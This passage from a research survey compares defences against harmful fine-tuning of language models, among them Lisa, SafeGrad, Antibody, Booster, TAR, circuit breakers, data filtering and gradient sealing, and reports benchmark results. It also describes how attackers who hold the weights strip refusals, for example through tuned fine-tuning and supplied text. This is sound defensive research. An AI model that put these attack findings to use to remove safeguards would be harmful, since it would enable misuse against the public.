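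In the SST2 experiment, Lisa reduced the harmfulness score from 51.6 to 40.2 and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 95%. The model was already weakly aligned and scored about 35 after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. Harmful data raised that score by 17 points without a defence and by about 5 with Lisa. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Lisa cut Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 52.3 to 36.8, but accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. On Mistral-7B, both measures improved.

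Much of the protection comes from the penalty. When Huang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the safety examples, the average score on SST2 was 32.5, lower than the full method's 39.6, but accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 87.0%. Without those examples, the penalty held the model close to its starting point, which preserved refusals but limited what the model could learn.

Lisa added 8% to training time and 3 gigabytes to memory use in these experiments, which used LoRA adapters. Both increases grow with the number of trainable parameters, because the method stores a second copy of them and compares the two, so they are much larger in full fine-tuning.

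### Blocking updates that weaken refusals

SafeInstr and Lisa add training on refusals to compete with the harmful examples. SafeGrad also changes the updates from the customer's data. At each step, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Yi and colleagues computed one gradient on the customer's data and another on safety examples, then compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

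The similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. These values are small, but the similarity stayed below zero throughout a run with 25% harmful data, so the gradients partly opposed each other the whole time.

When the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

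$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1).

1. The dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1. It is negative, so the gradients conflict.
2. The squared length of the safety gradient is 0² + 1² = 1.
3. The corrected task gradient is (3, −1) − (−1/1) × (0, 1) = (3, 0).
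4. SafeGrad adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a constant that is 1 by default. The final gradient is (3, 1).

Because training moves against the gradient, the original task gradient would have raised the second parameter and made the safety loss worse. The corrected gradient leaves that parameter unchanged, and the added safety gradient lowers it. Adding the two original gradients without the correction would give (3, 0), which does no damage in this case. But if the task gradient were (3, −2), the sum would be (3, −1) and refusals would weaken, whereas SafeGrad would still produce (3, 1). The guarantee holds only for small steps, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights.

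SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss. Ordinary training rewards the model for producing one particular refusal. SafeGrad keeps a frozen copy of the aligned model and compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token $v$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_v P_0(v) \log \frac{P_0(v)}{P(v)}$$

Here $P_0$ comes from the frozen model and $P$ from the model in training. The divergence is 0 if the two are equal and grows as they differ more. Each safety example therefore provides more information than a single correct answer would. With only ten safety examples, the harmfulness score was 4.6 with this loss and 31.5 with the ordinary one.

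Yi and colleagues report results on three aligned models fine-tuned on SST2, averaged over shares of harmful data from 5% to 25%. The harmfulness score fell from 49.4 to 4.0 on Gemma-3-4B, from 53.1 to 2.9 on Llama-3-8B and from 45.5 to 5.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each model.

The main drawback is the memory and time required. A run took 27.7 gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by time), compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. For companies with less computing power, Yi and colleagues recommend a version without the frozen model. It took 14.4 gigabyte-hours and scored 11.7 with 20% harmful data, compared with 4.4 for the full method.

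SafeGrad checks for a conflict at every step, whereas *SaLoRA* (2025), by Li, Si and colleagues, builds the restriction into the LoRA adapter before training starts. It adds a fixed safety module meant to keep the adapter's updates from disrupting the features that refusals depend on. The module alters the gradients that reach the trainable matrices $A$ and $B$, which makes these matrices harder to train.

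SaLoRA compensates by choosing a better starting point. An ordinary adapter starts with $BA$ equal to zero. SaLoRA takes sample inputs from the customer's task, uses the model's internal features on those inputs to find a low-rank part of the weights related to the task, and splits that part into $A$ and $B$. A residual matrix holds the rest of the original weights. Because the starting point depends on the task, the company has to prepare the adapter separately for each one. The SaLoRA paper includes no tests against harmful data.

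### Using attention patterns and refusal probabilities

Two methods from 2026 look for signs inside the model that it is learning harmful behaviour. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention sinks. An attention block contains several heads, and each head calculates how much attention each token gives to the others. In many heads, a large share of the attention goes to one token, usually the first in the text, even when its meaning is irrelevant. That token is the attention sink, and a head's sink value is the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink.

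For each head $h$, Liu and colleagues compare the sink value $\alpha_h$ on harmful answers with the value on refusals:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

The sink divergence $d_h$ is a head's sink value on harmful answers minus its sink value on refusals. Surgery adds a penalty to the task loss equal to $\lambda$ times the average of $\max(0, d_h)$ over all heads. For example, a head with a sink value of 0.52 on harmful answers and 0.50 on refusals has a divergence of 0.02 and adds to the penalty, while a head with values of 0.30 and 0.35 has a negative divergence and adds nothing. The company needs both harmful answers and refusals to compute the penalty.

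The evidence that sink divergence causes harmful behaviour is weak. In models trained with Lisa, the number of attention heads with a positive divergence rose only slightly, from 553 to 580, as the harmful share of the data rose from 0% to 50%, and this is only a correlation. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads of each type, which could have shown a causal effect. However, they report first that switching off the heads with positive divergence increased harmfulness, and then that it decreased harmfulness.

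Surgery still lowered the harmfulness score from 27.6 to 8.9 and raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 10% from a harmful dataset and the rest from GSM8K. It also lowered the harmfulness score from 27.3 to 11.3 on Qwen2.5-14B, and the Llama model did well on two other sets of harmful requests. However, the penalty needs tuning, since raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 made little difference on Llama but doubled the harmfulness score on Qwen to 22.2.

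*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the influence of each harmful example directly. The method acts during both safety training and fine-tuning, so the company must control both stages. During safety training, it looks for weights at which a small step towards harmful answers would reduce the loss on those answers only slightly, so that harmful examples have small gradients when fine-tuning starts.

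The second part gives every example in a batch a weight. For a request $x_i$ with a target answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. Suppose a batch contains two harmless examples with scores of 2 and 1 and a harmful one with a score of −3. With $\tau = 1$, their weights are 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005, so the harmful example has almost no effect on the update.

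However, the weights Antibody assigns to the examples in a batch always sum to 1. If every example were harmful, they would share that full weight, and only the earlier safety training would offer protection. In Nguyen and colleagues' main tests, at most 25% of the data was harmful, so the results don't show how Antibody would perform when a customer uploads only harmful data.

Fine-tuning could also make refusals less likely and so increase the weight of harmful examples. To prevent this, safety training includes a third loss, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step towards harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues measured each part's contribution on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K data with 20% harmful examples.

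| Defence | Harmfulness score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| Safety training that shrinks harmful gradients | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| The same, plus weighted examples | 4.4 | 13.8% |
| Full Antibody, with the extra refusal loss | 1.2 | 15.1% |

These results are averages over three runs. Antibody did less well on AlpacaEval, which contains varied open-ended instructions. It reduced the harmfulness score from 39.5 to 24.2, while Lisa reduced it to 11.4 with similar task performance. The AlpacaEval result comes from a single run, but it matters because many customers want a general assistant rather than a classifier or a mathematics solver.

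Antibody's safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, and each fine-tuning job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the safety training happens only once, but they acknowledge that the extra fine-tuning time recurs with every customer.

### Sensitivity to the data, the task and the learning rate

The best-documented weakness of these defences is their sensitivity to the share of harmful data. Yi and colleagues measured harmfulness scores for several defences using Gemma-3-4B and SST2, keeping the customer's dataset at 1,000 examples.

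| Harmful share | No defence | SafeInstr | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 4.2 |

For a company that expects only a few harmful examples, the more expensive SafeGrad would be no safer than SafeInstr. When harmful examples make up a larger share of the fine-tuning data, the difference between the two methods is far too large to be sampling error, since each score comes from 1,000 requests.

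Yi and colleagues also tested PTST, a much simpler defence in which the company fine-tunes the model without a safety system prompt and adds one at deployment. PTST averaged 11.7 over the same five shares, better than SafeInstr (22.8) and Lisa (32.8). It requires almost no extra computation, so a more elaborate defence should at least beat it.

Lisa performs poorly here, but not on every task. Four papers have tested it on both SST2 and GSM8K, and the table gives the harmfulness score without a defence and then with Lisa.

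| Test by | Model | Harmful share | SST2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 10% | 51.2 → 39.8 | 46.9 → 36.7 |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | average, 5% to 25% | 49.4 → 32.8 | 33.2 → 8.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 36.3 → 22.9 | 23.9 → 5.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10% | 34.2 → 18.7 | 27.6 → 14.8 |

In all four tests, the final harmfulness score was lower on GSM8K, but so was the undefended model's. Results also depend on the model. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, its harmfulness score was higher with Lisa than with no defence (32.2 compared with 27.3). A company should test a defence on its own model and on tasks like those of its customers.

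SafeGrad also scored worse when another team tested it. For Llama-3-8B and SST2, Yi and colleagues report an average of 2.9, while Liu and colleagues measured 16.1. Liu and colleagues updated all the parameters instead of training LoRA adapters, and used an older moderation model as the judge. Under that judge, Llama-3-8B scored 15.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K with no harmful examples, so the judge or the model's original weaknesses could account for much of the 16.1.

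Surgery scored well below that level, at 5.5 with harmless data and 8.9 with 10% harmful data. Over-refusal could be part of the reason, as with SafeMoE's very low scores.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a widely used version of the BeaverTails dataset has overlaps between the examples for safety training, attack and testing, and they built separate sets for their own experiments. Yi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used data from this version, so their scores may be too favourable. This is less of a concern for Surgery, which also scored well on two unrelated sets of harmful requests.

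A high learning rate, which makes each update larger, weakens most of these defences. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate when fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on GSM8K data, 10% of which was harmful. Each cell gives the harmfulness score, followed by GSM8K accuracy.

| Defence | Rate 0.0000005 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 / 47.7% | 27.6 / 64.7% | 43.2 / 8.7% |
| Lisa | 13.7 / 58.9% | 14.8 / 69.5% | 27.9 / 14.7% |
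| SafeGrad | 14.6 / 27.7% | 18.5 / 65.3% | 22.7 / 8.7% |
| AsFT | 15.3 / 27.5% | 16.1 / 68.2% | 19.3 / 71.7% |
| Surgery | 1.5 / 19.4% | 8.9 / 68.5% | 23.3 / 6.2% |

Liu and colleagues reply that an excessive learning rate makes training itself unstable. This is a reasonable explanation for Surgery's results, because the undefended model also lost most of its mathematical ability at the highest rate, and no company would deploy it. But it doesn't account for the results of AsFT, a method that limits updates according to a safety direction in the weights. AsFT reached its best accuracy at the highest rate and had the lowest harmfulness score there. Surgery's harmfulness score of 1.5 at the lowest rate is also unimpressive, because its accuracy was less than half that of the undefended model.

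Antibody has a similar limit. Its harmfulness score started to rise sharply at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default, and Nguyen and colleagues list this as a weakness. A fine-tuning service can avoid the problem by keeping the learning rate below that level, as long as its customers' tasks don't require a higher one.

The same comparison by Liu and colleagues also reports training times for full fine-tuning: 0.19 hours without a defence, 0.24 with Surgery, 0.42 with Lisa and 1.47 with SafeGrad. Lisa more than doubled the training time, whereas its designers measured an overhead of 8% with adapters. This is expected, because Lisa compares two copies of every trainable parameter and full fine-tuning trains many more parameters than adapters do.

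Combining defences can help. Huang and colleagues removed suspicious examples with a moderation model and then trained on the rest with Lisa. Averaged over datasets with 10% to 100% harmful examples, the harmfulness score was 39.1 with the filter alone, 39.9 with Lisa alone and 34.2 with both. Nguyen and colleagues paired Lisa with the alignment-stage defence Booster. On Llama-2-7B, the pair's average harmfulness score over three tasks was 1.8, close to Antibody's 1.3. On Gemma-2-9B, the pair did better than Antibody (2.7 compared with 4.7).

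### Repairing the weights after fine-tuning

A company can also let fine-tuning run normally and repair the model afterwards. It then doesn't have to design a defence that works at every learning rate and training length. Nguyen and colleagues say the main attraction is the greater control this gives the company. Three such methods often appear in comparisons.

Safe LoRA, by Hsu and colleagues (2024), projects the fine-tuned adapter weights into a "safe subspace", a limited set of directions in which changes should leave refusals intact. If the horizontal direction is safe and the vertical one is not, a total update of (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). The projection would also discard anything useful that the model had learned in the vertical direction. SafeGrad uses similar arithmetic but corrects each gradient during training, whereas Safe LoRA corrects the total update once.

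Antidote (Huang et al., 2025) identifies the weights that matter most for harmful answers and prunes them by setting them to zero. This works best if harmful answers and the customer's task depend on different weights, because pruning many weights that they share would damage both.

Safe Delta, by Lu and colleagues (2025), treats the repair as a budgeting problem. It adjusts the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning so that the model keeps as much task performance as possible while the total loss of safety stays within a limit. Suppose fine-tuning made three changes:

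| Change | Gain on the task | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 2, the best choice is to keep A and C and undo B, which gives a gain of 6. Safe Delta then adds a correction to the weights to offset the remaining safety loss. The result depends on how accurately the method estimates the gains and losses, and in a real model it must estimate them for a very large number of weights.

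The comparisons by Yi, Nguyen, Liu and their colleagues include no post-fine-tuning defences, so they provide no evidence on whether a company with a dense model should repair the weights after fine-tuning or protect them during it.

### Assumptions that a mixture-of-experts model might break

Each of these methods assumes something about how weight changes affect a model's answers. In an MoE model, weight changes can also affect which experts the router selects.

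Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa's alternating phases converge if the penalty $\rho$ is larger than a constant that limits how abruptly the gradients can change. In a mixture-of-experts model, the output can jump when the router switches experts, so there may be no such constant. For each defence, the table gives an assumption that routing might break.

| Defence | Assumption |
|---|---|
| SafeInstr | Learning to refuse the safety examples also protects requests that activate other experts. |
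| Lisa | Weights that stay close together produce similar behaviour. |
| SafeGrad | The safety gradient reflects every way in which a task update could weaken refusals, including a change of expert. |
| SaLoRA | Preserving safety features in the adapted layers also preserves the computation in later layers. |
| Surgery | Attention patterns reveal harmful learning even if refusals depend on the choice of expert. |
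| Antibody | The probability of a refusal changes gradually, so it remains a reliable guide throughout training. |
| Safe LoRA | An update in the safe subspace is safe whichever experts process the token. |
| Antidote | A sample of harmful requests activates all the weights that matter for harmful answers. |
| Safe Delta | The method can estimate the safety loss from a set of weight changes without tracking which experts the router selects. |

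## Safeguards built into the weights before release

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control how people fine-tune them, so any protection must be built into the weights before release. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. They have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains less. A developer can also attack its own model before release to estimate how dangerous it could become, although this adds no protection.

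### Safety training that anticipates an attack

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. They call this harmful embedding drift and think it probably explains why refusals fail. Their defence, Vaccine, trains the model to refuse even when something has disturbed its embeddings. Let $f(w, \epsilon)$ be the loss on safety examples for a model with weights $w$, after adding a perturbation $\epsilon$ to the embeddings. In outline, the objective is

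$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} \; f(w, \epsilon)$$

Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the perturbation, up to size $\rho$, that most damages refusals. The second computes the loss with that perturbation in place and updates the weights to reduce that loss.

As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever some internal value is above 0, and a harmful request produces a value of 0.2. A drift of −0.5 would make the model comply. Training against perturbations of up to 0.5 pushes the value for that request above 0.5, so the model would still refuse after the same drift.

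Vaccine perturbs every layer, so it must store gradients and perturbations for all of them. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes T-Vaccine, a variant that saves memory by perturbing only selected layers.

Vaccine learns only from harmful requests paired with refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also used harmful answers, which let them simulate the attack itself. If $f$ is the loss on safety examples and $h$ the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

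$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right)\right)$$

Booster penalises the expression in the large brackets, which is the amount by which one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, of size $\alpha$, would reduce the harmful loss. Suppose one set of weights has a harmful loss of 4.0 that a single step would cut to 3.0, while another has a loss of 3.0 that a step would cut to 2.9. With $\lambda$ at its default of 5, the penalties are 5 and 0.5, so Booster favours the second set, even though harmful answers are already more probable there. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the defended model started the attack with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary aligned model, but its loss fell slowly and was well above the ordinary model's after 2,000 steps.

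Minimising this objective exactly would require second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a large model. Booster ignores them and combines three ordinary gradients: one on safety examples, one on harmful answers, and one on harmful answers after the simulated step. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but later fine-tuning took no longer than usual.

RepNoise also uses harmful answers, but it is designed to destroy the information about them inside the model. As Huang and colleagues describe it, RepNoise penalises the statistical distance between the model's embeddings of harmful text and random Gaussian noise. If the embeddings look like noise, they should contain little information that an attacker could use in fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues object that harmful fine-tuning can sometimes reshape the embeddings again.

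TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, uses meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will behave after further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out its objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{ret}}(\theta)$$

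1. TAR draws a simulated attack $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and fine-tunes a copy of the weights $\theta$ for several steps, which gives $a(\theta)$.
2. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The loss $L_{\text{ret}}$ rises if the original model gets worse on harmless text, or if its hidden states on that text move away from where they started.
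4. TAR updates the original weights to reduce both losses.

Booster simulates one attack step and measures how fast the model is learning. TAR simulates more steps (4 to 16 when Kuo and colleagues trained it) and evaluates the attacked model's preferences. TAR's training takes a lot of compute and prepares the model only for attacks like the simulated ones. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks.

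SEAM, which Kuo and colleagues also describe, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general performance. It minimises the cosine similarity between the gradients on harmful answers and on harmless text. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse on harmless text.

Circuit breakers interfere with the computation that leads to a harmful answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain that the method trains LoRA adapters at several layers to keep hidden activations unchanged on harmless text and to make them orthogonal (at right angles) to the original activations on harmful text. For example, if a harmful request originally produced the activation (3, 4), the new one might be (4, −3), because the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers that relied on the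 original direction would then receive no signal along it. A developer must merge the adapters into the weights before publishing them, since users could otherwise leave the adapters out.

### Results for a fine-tuning service

Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models for customers, and compared it with RepNoise and Vaccine in that setting. They aligned Llama-2-7B with each method and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 SST2 examples, some of which they replaced with harmful ones. The table gives harmfulness scores.

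| Harmful share | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

Booster did much better than the other two without losing accuracy on the sentiment task. It also cut the score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B. The harmful answers in Booster's training and in the attack came from BeaverTails, as did the test requests, so Booster had an advantage it would lack against an attacker with different data.

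The benefit nearly disappeared on AlpacaEval, the dataset of open-ended instructions. Booster lowered the score only from 40.7 to 36.7, while Lisa, which acts during fine-tuning, lowered it to 14.3. Like Booster, Antibody tries to slow the learning of harmful answers through its safety training, and it also did worse than Lisa on this dataset.

Booster can also backfire if the developer chooses the wrong settings. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 100 gave a score of 77.2, and raising the step size $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 gave 72.4, both more than twice the undefended model's 33.7. Simulating the attack with 20 harmful answers gave a score of 54.0, compared with 5.1 when using 50. A developer therefore needs to test the finished model under attack before relying on it.

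### Results against an attacker who holds the weights

TamperBench is a much harder test, and all 21 of its models, including the five hardened ones, had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Those five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published, including one trained with TAR, one with circuit breakers, and one with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. Hossain and colleagues give these figures for TAR and CRL:

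| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before the attack | Worst-case StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 |

TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but it severely weakened the model, which had lost more than three-quarters of its advantage over guessing before anyone attacked it. The lower score may also exaggerate the protection, because a model this weak probably writes worse answers of every kind, including harmful ones.

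CRL kept the model's general ability and gave some protection against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model's average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

The designers of each published checkpoint chose which model to use, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, with the recommended settings, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, CRL and two others changed the average score under malicious attack by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

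To check whether the recommended settings were wrong for these models, Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and TAR-V (a version of TAR from the T-Vaccine code) against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. Booster cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR-V cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But against the full-strength LoRA fine-tuning attack, every version of both defences scored 0.82 or more, whether tuned or not.

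The tuned defences also reduced general ability. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 percentage points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning. Many developers would not accept a loss of 8 points, nearly a fifth of the model's score, for protection that works only against weak attacks.

### Whether the strong attack is a fair test

Which test of Booster is more relevant depends on who would use the defence. Booster was designed for fine-tuning services. Its paper reports tests with up to 20% harmful data and acknowledges that the harmfulness score rises with that share. Booster's failure when all the data is harmful and the attacker can search for the best settings doesn't contradict those results. For a fine-tuning service, the weakened attack is more relevant, although it is milder than the paper's own tests, which used at least 5% harmful data and about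 2,000 training steps.

The strong attack is a fair test for a developer who publishes weights, because an attacker can use only harmful data and try many settings. It is also a fair test of TAR, which was designed to protect open-weight models.

Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences only against the weakened attack, so settings chosen for the strong attack might resist it better. Models defended with those settings would probably lose more general ability, as the TAR checkpoint did.

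Results from attacks at two strengths also don't show where between them a defence fails. Huang and colleagues' tests partly fill this gap for Booster. They kept the harmful share at 10% and increased the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples, which raised the number of harmful examples from 50 to 250. The harmfulness score rose from 3.8 to 50.9 with Booster and from 13.6 to 75.3 without a defence. Booster therefore raised the number of harmful examples an attacker needs, but a few hundred were still enough. More tests of this kind would help developers judge how much harder a safeguard makes an attack.

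Fine-tuning isn't the only threat, and Kuo and colleagues found that safeguards of this kind also fail against simpler approaches.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data

The methods above try to block access to things the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the learning. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either ordinary data or data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their full filter has two stages:

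1. A program looks for terms on a blocklist and keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small language model, fine-tuned on documents that experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document the blocklist catches, about 8% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless biology.

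O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous itself. A model can score 46% on the full test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

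The filtered models knew much less of this material than the unfiltered one and did about as well on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered topics, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining can withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but made no difference to the filtered models. This makes sense because harmless text can weaken a mechanism that suppresses knowledge but can't supply knowledge the model never had.

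These are the strongest resistance figures for any safeguard discussed so far, but they don't mean an attack would be expensive. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The attacker also needs the right data, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting it would be a serious obstacle.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. However, none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

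People disagree about how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the relevant text can read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models. In that case, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this directly in large models.

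Teaching the model false information also did little to help. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote scientific texts to contain errors and added them to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. This increased resistance only slightly and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, possibly because the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

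Only a developer who pretrains the model can filter its pretraining data, and filtering covers only the topics that the developer chose in advance. It also doesn't teach the model to refuse. In their review of the evidence, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can limit knowledge of whole scientific fields but does little to change general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning could therefore remove a filtered model's refusals as easily as any other model's, and the filtered model could still help with fraud or harassment.

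Partial filtering may achieve very little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both models were trained to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology tests. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but the result is plausible, since a model that reads half of a large collection on a subject may still learn most of what the collection contains. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant text, and their models were also much smaller. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

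### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that tries to make a chosen subject hard to learn, whether or not the model already knows it. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier methods for removing knowledge change what a model says at release but leave it able to learn quickly. In one of their experiments, a model treated with an existing method, RMU, could reproduce almost none of a set of forbidden facts (a score of 0.032), but fine-tuning on those facts raised the score to 0.257.

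Their method works on the gates in a model's feed-forward blocks. Each gate multiplies its input $x$ by a list of weights to get a number $u$, then passes $u$ through an activation function, which in Llama and Qwen models is $\phi(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. The gradient that updates the gate's weights is

$$c\,\phi'(u)\,x$$

where $c$ depends on the rest of the network. The slope $\phi'(u)$ is about 0.93 when $u = 1$ but only about −0.01 when $u = -6$. If $u$ is strongly negative on a forbidden subject, training on that subject will barely change the gate's weights. Li and colleagues call this sealing the gate.

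1. They briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on sample data from the forbidden subject and note which gates become more active.
2. They discard the copy, return to the original weights and select the gates whose values rose most.
3. They train the original model with a penalty equal to the average of $\max(0, u - \tau)^2$ over the selected gates, where $\tau$ is a negative threshold. With $\tau = -6$, a gate at $u = 1$ would add 49 to the average and a gate at −6 or below would add nothing.

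The full objective adds this penalty to one loss that suppresses forbidden answers and another that preserves normal behaviour:

$$L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{seal}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{ret}}$$

In one model that Li and colleagues examined, the sealing was partial. The average gradient magnitude at the selected gates fell by about 24% on the forbidden data and by 11% on normal data.

After 125 steps of fine-tuning on related text, an undefended Zephyr-7B scored 65.4% on WMDP-Bio and the sealed model scored 34.1%. The eight other defences also kept the score at 40% or lower. One of them, RMU, reached 34.8%, and its difference from sealing is smaller than the sampling error, which is almost 3 points on a test of this size. The attack was also short compared with the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

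Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about invented authors. When the defender and the attacker had different facts about the same authors, sealing gave no real protection on the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B. Midway through the attack, the sealed model scored 92.9 for reproducing the attacker's facts and the undefended one scored 90.9. When the defender trained on the same data the attacker later used, the sealed model scored 45.1 at that point, but it eventually reached 96.1 while keeping most of its general ability. Sealing was more effective on some smaller models. On Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, the highest score an attacker could reach without badly damaging the model fell from 50.1 to 27.9, even when the defender and the attacker had different data. So far, there is little reason to expect gradient sealing to stop a determined attacker, especially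 on larger models.

### Measuring the worst case before release

If no safeguard can reliably survive fine-tuning, a developer needs to know what would happen without one. Wallace and colleagues tried to answer this question for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

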